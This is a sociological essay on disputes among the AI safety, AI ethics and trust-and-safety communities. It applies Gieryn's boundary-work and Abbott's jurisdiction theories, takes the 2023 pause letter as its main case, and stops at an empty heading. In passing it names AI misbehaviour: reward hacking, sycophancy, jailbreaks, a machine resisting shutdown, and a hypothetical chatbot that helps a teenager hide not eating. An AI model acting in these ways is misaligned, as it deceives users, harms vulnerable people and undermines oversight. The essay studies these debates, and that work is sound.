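# Boundary disputes among AI safety, AI ethics and platform integrity communities, and their effect on work on AI risk

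## The three communities and the start of their disputes

Three communities of experts work on the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. The AI safety community studies how capable AI systems might escape human control, help people carry out serious attacks, or cause a catastrophe. The AI ethics community studies discrimination, accountability, labour and power in systems that companies and governments already use. The integrity community consists of staff who deal with fraud, abuse and harmful content on online services, and researchers who study that work. Most companies call this work trust and safety.

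Members of these communities often study the same systems, and sometimes the same failure. But since about 2020 they have argued more and more openly over which harms deserve attention first, who may define "AI safety", and who should receive funding and credit. These disputes matter outside research because governments look to these experts for advice. If each community thinks a problem belongs to another, nobody may work on it. But rival communities may also notice more than a single one would, because each has its own suspicions.

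### The AI safety community

The AI safety community grew out of writing about machines that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the design features that he thought would make a mind of human or greater ability benevolent. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A year later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named the wider subject existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed machine intelligence with nuclear war and nanotechnology among the possible causes of human extinction. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warned that people overrate how well they understand AI and so may overlook the risks that matter most.

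Both men wanted the research done before the technology arrived, because nobody can learn from extinction by trial and error. That reasoning appealed to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and to longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how this community sustains itself, traces its growth through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed many of the community's projects through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved later that year when his exchange collapsed.

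*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by machine learning researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave the subject a second beginning. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's designers choose the wrong objective, it may knock over a vase because that is the faster route (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). If the right objective is impractical to check often, the robot has to guess whether a stray phone is rubbish, because it can seldom ask the owner (scalable oversight). Even with a sound objective, learning can go wrong. The robot may experiment by putting a wet mop into a power socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from the office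 to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* grouped Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's institutes under "futurist community", described their work as more philosophical than its own, and said that talk of superintelligent agents can lead to needless speculation. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper listed fairness, privacy and abuse under a separate heading, "related problems in safety", and expressed hope for a fruitful exchange with the people who studied them. The text that brought AI safety into mainstream machine learning therefore already treated the main concerns of the other two communities as related but separate, although on friendly terms.

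Many safety researchers now work in AI companies and independent nonprofits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem that they built largely apart from universities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to AI safety, so they added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection to get a representative set of papers. This community typically considers it a failure when a system pursues the wrong goal, hides what it is doing, or gives way under attack. The usual evidence is an experiment on a model, a benchmark score or a formal argument, and researchers often accept a failure provoked in the laboratory as a warning of one outside it.

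### The AI ethics community

The AI ethics community began by studying systems already used to make decisions about people. In 2015 and 2016, researchers were writing about discrimination in predictive models and hiring software, and Amodei and colleagues cited several of these papers. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Its reporters found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Two years later, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

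Buolamwini and Gebru presented that study in 2018 at the first meeting of what is now the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) began the same year. These became the community's main venues, and by July 2025 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had collected 942 papers from FAccT and 833 from AIES. Contributors come from computer science, law, philosophy, and science and technology studies, which examines how social arrangements shape technology. Most work in universities, advocacy groups or research teams at technology companies.

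Ethics researchers start from the people affected when they define failure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found words for racial disparity, injustice and lack of recourse (having no way to challenge an automated decision) almost only in the ethics papers, and words for catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks almost only in the safety papers. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers tend to trace failures to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace them to an institution that reproduces old inequalities at scale. In the case of the court program, an engineer might look for a better formula for predicting reoffending, while an ethics researcher would probably first ask why arrest records, which partly reflect where the police patrol, should be used to measure crime at all, and who agreed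 to let a score influence a sentence.

Evidence here includes audits that compare error rates between groups, as well as interviews, fieldwork and projects in which affected people help set the questions. Other communities do not adopt these methods easily. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers across safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Nearly everyone wanted more evidence about AI's effects on people, but technical researchers tended to value studies with human subjects less than their colleagues did, and worked across disciplines less often. The survey mainly reached people who attend a conference meant to unite the two fields, so these differences may well be larger elsewhere.

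### The integrity community

Integrity work began as a chore that the owners of websites and chat rooms did themselves. In the 1990s they removed spam and blocked troublemakers, and almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. The auction site eBay was an early exception. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) uses company documents to trace the term "trust and safety" at eBay between 1995 and 2007. eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had hoped that traders would police one another, while Meg Whitman, who later ran the company, wanted a centrally regulated "well-lit marketplace". In Guarna's account, "trust and safety" reconciled the two by presenting control over users as protection for them, and other platforms then adopted the practice.

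Social media greatly increased the amount of platform integrity work, and laws shaped how companies did it. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) shielded companies from liability for what users post and left them free to remove it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) goes further by requiring large platforms to assess and reduce risks. In *Trust and Safety's Blindspots*, Del Campo and Álvarez Ugarte (2025) object that trust and safety practice, shaped by advertisers' wishes and legal caution, puts safety before free expression.

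The word "integrity" became prominent through Facebook, whose Civic Integrity team dealt with threats to elections. According to a profile of the former Facebook engineer Sahar Massachi (Brandeis University, 2022), documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen released in 2021 showed executives disregarding the team's recommendations. Massachi and another former employee, Jeff Allen, founded the Integrity Institute that year. Their founding statement, *A note from our Founders*, compares integrity workers to city planners who build speed bumps and sewers, and argues that they owe a duty to the public as well as to their employers. The comparison implies that platforms should be redesigned so that abuse spreads less, and should rely less on deleting posts one at a time.

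"Trust and safety" has nevertheless largely displaced "integrity work". Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, judge that it is winning and point to an international standard that adopted it in 2025. The term had a head start at eBay, and a professional association formed around it in 2020, followed by a journal in 2021 and an industry glossary in 2023. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Creating an Academic Discipline in Online Trust & Safety* extended the name from company teams to a field of academic research. The term's breadth probably helped too, since Shulruff and Menking count marketplaces, dating apps and location trackers as part of the work, whereas Allen and Massachi wrote mainly about social platforms.

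Neither term means the same as "information integrity", which researchers and international bodies use for the study of false and misleading information and of ways to keep public information reliable. Trust and safety teams and information integrity researchers both deal with online propaganda. But many trust and safety teams also handle payment fraud and stolen accounts, which are not public information problems, and information integrity also covers false stories in printed newspapers, which are outside platform teams' work.

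To integrity staff, a product can fail even when it works exactly as its engineers intended, for example when a scammer uses a messaging service to find victims. Their evidence is user reports, account records, investigations of individual cases and counts of what they removed. Confidentiality agreements keep much of it inside companies, which is one reason integrity work hardly appears in studies of the AI divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection and Roytburg and Miller's both compare only safety with ethics. Integrity work also lacks some marks of a profession, since it requires no licence or set training. Researchers disagree about whom it serves. Denyer Willis concluded in 2023, after 64 interviews, that integrity staff mainly protect their companies, while Shulruff and Menking, after 47 interviews, found people who mainly wanted to protect users.

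### A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice

Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot, over several hours, that she has almost stopped eating. The chatbot sympathises, then suggests ways to hide this from her parents. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64% of American teenagers used chatbots, and counts about 100 bills on chatbots in state legislatures that year, 16 of which became law. Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* (2025) reported lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Character.AI and Google over alleged harm to teenagers, including suicides.

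A safety researcher would probably start with the model. One possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which training can strengthen when people rate agreeable answers highly. Another is jailbreaking, in which a user's wording gets past the safeguards, perhaps by accident. The researcher would replay the conversation hundreds of times at varying lengths, find when the safeguards failed, and repeat the test after retraining.

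An ethics researcher would be more likely to start with the girl and the company. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list emotional over-reliance on AI among ethics topics, and a researcher studying it would ask why the product sounds like a friend, whether the company profits from long conversations, whether anyone consulted teenagers or clinicians before release, and what the girl's family can do now. This researcher would learn more from interviews with young users than from a benchmark.

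Integrity staff would search the logs to see how many other accounts show the same pattern, check whether the service knew the user was a minor, and ask why the conversation never reached a human reviewer. *AI Chatbots and Youth Mental Health*, by Jay, Davis and colleagues, reviews research on such cases so that integrity teams can act on it.

These approaches start from different points, and a competent inquiry would eventually cover them all, but the order affects what gets fixed. Retraining the model could stop this advice but leave in place a product built to keep a lonely child talking until two in the morning. An age check might protect her but leave the fault in the model, where adults could still encounter it.

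### People in two communities, or in none

Some of the most direct work on that example comes from outside all three communities. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that advises families on media, tested chatbots and found that they often missed a crisis when its signs were spread over several messages. The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, demands in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* that safeguards hold up over long sessions. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the engineers who formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system could also describe their work as "safety".

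Many other people belong to two communities. In Roytburg and Miller's collection of conference papers, 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, or 51%, had used both safety and ethics terms. This is a loose test, since a single borrowed term is enough to count an author as mixed, and it measures topics rather than loyalties. It does rule out two completely separate camps. Bo and colleagues sorted their respondents by type of research for similar reasons. *Measuring the Machine (2026)* uses the labels "AI-Ethics" and "AI-Safety" for convenience, and notes that alignment research (on making AI act as people intend) sometimes counts as a third camp.

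### How the quarrels became public, 2020 to 2023

There was already friction in the summer of 2016, when Conn attended four White House symposia on AI and noticed how often speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). Such remarks stayed mostly among specialists.

In December 2020 Gebru, by then co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 the company dismissed her co-leader, Margaret Mitchell. The conflict was between ethics researchers and Google, and the AI safety community had little part in it, but it drew public attention to whether company-funded research was independent. Integrity workers were having a similar experience. Facebook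 broke up its Civic Integrity team the same month Gebru left Google, and Haugen's disclosures followed in 2021.

The quarrel between ethics and safety sharpened at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, failed. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, accused effective altruism of steering AI research and feeding a race to spread harmful systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Mitchell and two co-authors published a critical reply within days. Integrity workers took neither side, and in April Mehta, Amos and colleagues complained in *Why AI May Make Integrity Jobs Harder* that industry hype and "Skynet-style panic" both obscured existing harms. They proposed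 that integrity workers teach AI developers what can go wrong. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

By November the argument had reached heads of government. The British government invited ministers, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park for a summit on the safety of the most advanced models. Shortly before it opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, called it a missed opportunity in an open letter and objected that it excluded the workers and communities that AI already affected. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, the American vice-president, Kamala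 Harris, asked whether it was not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

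## Boundary-work: how experts draw lines around their field

When Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm could be existential for one old man, she was disputing what "existential" means, which affects who counts as an expert. People who audit insurance software are experts on existential risk if the word covers his case, but not if it covers only extinction and permanent catastrophe.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called arguments of this kind boundary-work. He defined it as scientists attributing selected characteristics to science to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. These characteristics may concern science's practitioners, methods, stock of knowledge, values or organisation. Scientists can usually choose among several true descriptions of science, and they tend to select the one that compares well with a rival.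 Gieryn likened the rival to a literary foil, such as Watson, who helps readers know Sherlock Holmes better. He was writing about statements to the public and to politicians, but he expected to find the same style in disputes between specialties within science, which are closer to the situation in AI.

### Gieryn's three cases

John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution in London, lectured the public on the progress of science for much of the later nineteenth century. Public support for research was meagre, and Tyndall thought the clergy's authority was one reason. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871 after public prayers, clergymen credited the prayers. Tyndall encouraged a proposal to have the whole nation pray for the patients of one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious debate. In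 arguments with the clergy, Tyndall described science as practically useful, grounded in observation, sceptical of authority and free of emotion.

Tyndall had a different difficulty with engineers. Many Britons believed that self-taught men in workshops, not scientists, had produced the steam engine and the telegraph. So when he compared science with mechanics, he praised it for nearly opposite qualities. He now called science theoretical, because scientists looked behind the facts for causes. A brewer, he said, knew from experience how to make good beer but could not explain why a batch went sour. He also said that mechanics wanted money while scientists wanted knowledge, and that science, like Homer's *Iliad*, did not need to be useful. Gieryn thinks he made this last argument because Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, held that industrialists who profited from research could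 pay for it, and because Oxford and Cambridge were unlikely to make room for a subject whose main attraction was profit.

Tyndall did not always win. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses from 1866, but officials preferred the engineers' recommendations, and he resigned in protest in 1882. Gieryn believes that the wider campaign helped science, whose share of British civil spending had reached 3.6% by 1914. His evidence is mainly that the growth came after the campaign.

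The second case comes from Edinburgh in the early 1800s. Phrenologists taught that the brain consists of separate organs for separate mental faculties, and that the size of each can be felt as a bump on the skull. Until about 1820 their leading Scottish advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists and their allies set out to end that reputation, arguing that his religious and political aims had spoiled his judgement and that his theory was too vague to test. The philosopher William Hamilton examined the cerebellum, which Combe connected with sexual appetite and believed to be larger in men, and found it larger in women. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also told audiences to observe nature and judge for themselves, while Hamilton insisted that only experts could follow the finer points. Combe failed to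 get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiologists later took over some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, but did not accept Combe as one of them.

Gieryn's last case was a year old when he wrote. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from open American research, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering meeting in San Diego. The next month a panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported that university research had contributed very little to the problem. It blamed equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade, and recommended leaving university research free of controls. This argument relied on a firm line between basic research and its applications. But when the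 panel turned to funding, it reminded legislators that America's technological lead depended on basic research. Gieryn accepts that both statements can be true, since basic knowledge turns into products over time. But he points out that the panel blurred the line when it wanted funding, after drawing it clearly to avoid controls.

### Occasions, strains and interests

From these cases Gieryn derived three occasions on which experts are likely to do boundary-work.

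- **Expansion.** Experts want authority over ground that another occupation claims, so they sharpen the contrast with that occupation, as Tyndall did with the clergy and the engineers.
- **Monopolization.** Experts want to keep authority and resources from rivals who claim the same title, so they label the rivals "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". The anatomists treated Combe this way.
- **Protection of autonomy.** Experts want to keep outsiders from controlling their work, so they put the blame for its consequences on somebody else, as the Academy's panel did.

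Gieryn saw more than opportunism in Tyndall's two descriptions of science, and he explained them by combining two older theories about why groups hold the ideologies they do. Talcott Parsons and his followers explained ideologies by strains, meaning the conflicting demands that a social role makes on people. Marx and Karl Mannheim explained them by interests, and treated ideas as weapons in a struggle for advantage. Gieryn argued that strains supply the available descriptions and interests guide the choice among them. For example, research is both pure and applied, and it is open to anyone's scrutiny although in practice experts judge it. A speaker who needs a flattering description of science can therefore choose from several honest ones, and will probably use the one that suits the audience.

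This is why Gieryn refused to accuse Tyndall, the anatomists or the panel of bad faith. He argued that explaining everything they said by self-interest would require a very gullible public and thoroughly cynical scientists. But explaining it only as a response to strains would overlook that scientists also compete for money and power.

AI safety has a similar tension because it combines foresight about machines that nobody has built with engineering on machines that exist. Amodei and colleagues stressed the engineering when writing for machine learning researchers. A speaker who wants a government to act early has more reason to stress the foresight. Likewise, an AI ethics audit is often both a technical measurement and a demand for justice, and researchers can present it as either.

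### Disagreement, demarcation and epistemic culture

An argument between experts becomes boundary-work when one of them tells the audience that it need not weigh the other's view, because the other belongs to a sect or is really doing politics. If one researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will escape human control this century and another thinks the chance is negligible, they are disagreeing about AI, however angrily they do it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes this difference in probabilities as one of the roots of the conflict between safety and ethics. It adds a difference in values, since safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. As a rough test, a claim is probably boundary-work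 if it would be settled by evidence about the person whose view is being dismissed, rather than by evidence about AI.

Gieryn also distinguished his subject from the philosophers' problem of demarcation, the search for a property that all science has and nothing else does. Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be one that observations could refute, and Larry Laudan dismissed the search as a pseudo-problem. Gieryn took no side and asked how people draw the line in practice, such as when schools teach chemistry and not alchemy, or when an editor rejects a manuscript as unscientific. One can therefore say that the anatomists did boundary-work against Combe and also think that his theory failed Popper's test.

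The term "epistemic culture", associated with the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, means a group's shared way of producing and checking knowledge. Two groups can have very different cultures without anyone drawing a line between them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises earlier fieldwork that described the AI safety community as a close-knit network that has its own jargon and relies heavily on trust and reputation. Such habits would make the community hard to enter even if every member wanted newcomers. The people Bo and colleagues interviewed described a barrier of this sort. They thought the goals of safety and ethics researchers were compatible, but some had trouble finding the right experts in the other field.

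But experts can use cultural differences for boundary-work. In August 2023 Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, co-wrote an opinion piece for Scientific American that drew on the two communities' different publishing habits. It called AI laboratories' reports pseudoscientific and recommended the work of scholars who practise peer review. "Pseudo" is one of the labels that Gieryn listed under monopolization.

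The main limit of boundary-work as a concept is that it explains only how experts draw a line, not which side is right about the risk. The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations and posts to protect, but they were still correct that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Gieryn declined to judge whether the Academy's advice was good for national security, and left that to the public and its legislators. Similarly, evidence that people get grants by warning of extinction is a reason to check their warnings carefully, but it does not show how likely extinction is. The same goes for evidence that an ethics researcher's career would suffer if those warnings were true.

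Another difficulty is that an analyst can easily find interests after the fact, because almost anything an expert says in public serves some professional interest. Gieryn himself often hedges his account of the anatomists' motives with words like "perhaps" and "may". Boundary-work also does not explain who ends up in charge of a problem, which is the subject of Andrew Abbott's theory of jurisdiction.

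### The pause letter and the reply

The exchange of March 2023 is a good test of the concept because both texts are short and were written for the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) proposed a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and a government-imposed moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter is dated 22 March and has 31,810 signatures. It also had wide support outside research, at least in the United States. *Measuring the Machine* reports that 59% of 2,407 people there backed the 2023 open letters in an online survey by Rethink, a group within the effective altruism movement.

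On 31 March Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) answered the Future of Life Institute's letter in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. She had left over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), whose title compares language models to parrots because they string likely words together without understanding them. The letter cited this paper to support its opening sentence, on the profound risks of AI, so Gebru, Bender and colleagues were objecting to a letter that relied partly on their own work.

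**Claims about AI.** The institute wrote that AI systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, that laboratories were racing to build stronger ones, and that not even the builders could understand, predict or reliably control them. Gebru and colleagues considered the "powerful digital minds" in the letter imaginary. They argued that writing about software as though it had a mind leads people to trust its output and forget that its builders are responsible for it. They listed three current harms: companies exploited workers and took data on a massive scale, synthetic media spread oppressive ideas and damaged the supply of information, and power was collecting in a few hands. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Mitchell, Gebru's co-author, also said nobody could tell what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". These statements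 are all about machines, their makers or the wording of a rule, and someone could investigate them without asking who made the claims.

The two sides agreed more on what to do about AI than on how to describe it. The institute wanted watermarks on synthetic media, audits, new regulators, and liability for harm. Gebru and colleagues wanted companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out. They said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and had already made them in "our 2021 peer-reviewed paper" (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

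Both texts contain an attempt at expansion, in the form of a claim about who should have a say in decisions about AI. The institute wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" and wanted independent outside experts to audit and oversee the laboratories' safety rules, which would have given outsiders authority over choices that companies regarded as their own. It also asked for public money for technical AI safety research. Gebru and colleagues agreed that tech leaders should not decide, but they did not want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to decide either. They wanted a say for the people whom AI affects most, among them migrants who face digital border controls, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. A month later, Mehta and colleagues made a similar bid on behalf of integrity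 workers when they offered to teach AI developers.

Monopolization is easier to see in the reply than in the letter. Gebru and colleagues attributed the institute's concerns to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" and contrasted "fearmongering and AI hype" with their own peer-reviewed paper. Both sides claimed expertise on the dangers of AI, much as Combe and the anatomists had both claimed to be scientists. The charge of ideology resembles the anatomists' complaint about Combe's religious mission. Mitchell also alleged a vested interest, telling Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

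The reply also shows how a strain supplies arguments for boundary-work. It appeals to peer review, as the anatomists appealed to trained opinion, and to ordinary people, as Combe did. These appeals are compatible, because it gives peer review as a reason to trust certain research and exposure to harm as a reason to give certain people a voice in decisions. So, as with Tyndall, there is no need to suspect bad faith.

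The institute cited its critics as authorities rather than trying to expel them. Its president, Max Tegmark, defended this in a part of the Reuters story that BusinessWorld carried, saying that citing people claims their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter. He added that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. A less friendly reader might compare this to how physiologists made use of Gall but kept Combe out. Safety advocates have been dismissive in other exchanges, and Bristow and colleagues record that some called ethics researchers' concerns "pet issues".

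Protection of autonomy fits least well. The closest example is the Future of Life Institute's assurance that it wanted to pause only the race towards ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that companies could keep using systems already on the market. As in the Academy's 1982 report, the danger is confined to one part of the work and everyone else may carry on. Many signatories were computer scientists who would have lost nothing from such a pause. But the Academy's panel was resisting controls while the institute was asking for them, and the institute may have kept its request narrow simply because that is good drafting. Gebru and colleagues blamed companies, but nobody was threatening to regulate their own research, so they had no need to protect their autonomy.

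### Claims that resist the sorting

The charge of "hype" includes both kinds of claim. It means that AI systems are weaker than the institute supposed, which is a claim about machines, and that readers should distrust anyone who thinks they are stronger. The two meanings are hard to separate because a person who badly overrates a technology is a poor guide to it.

Gebru and colleagues objected that the letter ignored present harms. They were right about labour and data, since the institute did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. But they overstated the case on propaganda and concentrated power. The institute did ask whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda, and the letter's line about unelected tech leaders at least touches on concentrated power.

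Ethics researchers' demand that affected people should have a say is clearly a claim about who may speak, but it is hard to call it self-serving. Someone with no stake in any research field could make the same demand on democratic grounds, and it would be just as strong. It is still possible that ethics researchers would end up speaking for these people, since they study them.

The signatories are the hardest to sort. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". In a summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec list the respondents' worries, including misinformation,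 lost jobs, the power of large companies and abusive conditions for workers who label training data. Gebru and colleagues had accused the letter of ignoring several of these harms. The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot show how common such views were among all the signatories, but it is enough to show that a signature was weak evidence of longtermism.

Gieryn expected boundaries to move as circumstances changed, and the institute's later letters differ from the first. In October 2023 it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in a letter on both present harms and emerging threats. In a 2025 statement it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included religious leaders and political figures from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI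 Safety Newsletter 65*. A declaration of March 2026 warned that AI could concentrate power in unaccountable institutions, a complaint also made in the reply. It is unclear from the letters alone whether the institute was looking for a larger coalition or its staff had come to agree with some of their critics.

The critics have changed their position less. DAIR reissued its March reply when industry leaders signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, as Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported. Three years later, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

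## Jurisdiction: who decides what counts as AI safety

Somebody has to decide whether a given model is safe enough to release, and that person will consult some experts and leave out others. In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott studied how occupations win this kind of authority, comparing professions in nineteenth- and twentieth-century England, France and America. He called the accepted link between a profession and its work "jurisdiction". In his view, professions form a single system, because when one takes over a problem, another usually has to give it up.

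Abbott's model can be applied to the three AI communities even though he wrote about doctors, lawyers and librarians, and none of the communities is a profession in the everyday sense. He cared less about licences and diplomas than about what an occupation can do with its knowledge.

### How an occupation takes over a problem

Abbott, whose doctoral research was on psychiatry, borrowed his vocabulary from medicine. A professional starts with a diagnosis, which places a messy case in a category the profession recognises, and ends with a treatment. Between them comes inference, the reasoning needed when the category alone does not determine the treatment. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of professional boundaries in the surgical care of older people, quotes Abbott's summary that expert knowledge lets an occupation "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it".

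Suppose a chatbot produces a tirade against an ethnic group. A safety researcher might call this a failure of robustness, meaning that the model's safeguards broke down under unusual input, and would train the model further on similar attacks. An ethics researcher might call it a representational harm, in which a system demeans a group of people, and would ask what was in the training data and who chose it. Integrity staff would probably see a breach of the hate speech policy, filter the output, and suspend the user if they had provoked it. All three could be right, but the company has one budget for the problem, and whoever provides the explanation it accepts will have a strong say in how it responds.

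Inference helps explain why professions lose some work easily. If the treatment follows from the diagnosis by a fixed rule, cheaper workers or a machine can do the job. A 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, cites his example of library cataloguing. Cataloguing was an esoteric skill until librarians wrote down the rules, after which the work passed down to clerical staff.

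Abstraction, by contrast, helps a profession gain new work. Any occupation can obtain a licence, as beauticians do, or write a code of ethics, as estate agents do, but Abbott thought that only abstract knowledge allows an occupation to redefine its problems and take over new ones. In a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008), he lists alcoholism, mental illness, hyperactivity in children and obesity as problems that medicine had taken over. Once people accept that heavy drinking is a disease, doctors have a better claim to deal with it than priests or magistrates. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, uses the same idea that a successful profession describes existing problems in new ways that bring them into its own domain.

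A claim to jurisdiction can be very ambitious. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* (Jappe, Pithan and Heinze, 2018) cites Abbott's account of psychiatrists who challenged lawyers over crime. The psychiatrists claimed to understand the whole system for classifying crimes and assigning personal responsibility better than lawyers did, which went well beyond asking to treat some prisoners.

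The AI safety community's most useful abstraction is misalignment, a mismatch between what people want from a system and what it does. The word can cover a flattering chatbot, a hiring program that marks women down and a machine that resists being switched off. Ethics researchers have a similarly broad term in "sociotechnical system", which lets them treat almost any fault in a machine as a fault in the institution around it. The integrity community lacks a comparable abstraction, because much of its knowledge concerns particular scams on particular platforms. By Abbott's standard, this is a bigger weakness than lacking a licence. Allen and Massachi's comparison of integrity workers to city planners looks like an attempt to supply one.

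### Arenas and settlements

Occupations press their claims in three arenas: public opinion, the law and the workplace. They try to persuade the public that a problem is of a kind they understand. They seek formal rights, such as a monopoly on prescribing drugs, from legislatures, courts and officials. In the workplace, they compete over who does the task, often with little regard for the official boundaries. The arenas affect one another. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, which examines arguments between doctors and nurses over prescribing, notes that professions adjust their claims to the laws governments make.

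Few contests end in outright victory. As Abbott put it, "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around". *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) sets out the five lesser settlements he described. The list below adds full jurisdiction.

| Settlement | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One profession controls the problem | Psychotherapists who took over personal troubles from the clergy |
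| Subordination | One profession directs another | Nurses working under doctors |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One group controls the knowledge and lets others practise | Nurses supplying medicines under a protocol that a team of specialists wrote |
| Division of labour | Two groups hold separate parts as equals and depend on each other | Architects and engineers on a building |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One group may interpret or modify what another does | Clergy explaining the meaning of an illness that a doctor has diagnosed |
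| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | Lawyers for large companies and lawyers for private individuals |

Disputes over the same task can be settled in several of these ways. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found seven countries where nurses could prescribe medicines, independently in some and only under a doctor's supervision in others. Nurses tended to get wider powers where the aim of the reform was efficiency. So the settlement depended partly on what the people paying for health care wanted, not only on which profession had the better argument.

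Abbott's model is better at explaining than at predicting. According to the 2019 review, the model has many variables and no formula for weighing them, so it can indicate where a contest will break out but not who will win. It also works best when the contestants want the same thing, as they do in AI, where all of them have some use for the word "safety".

### A definition wide enough for everyone

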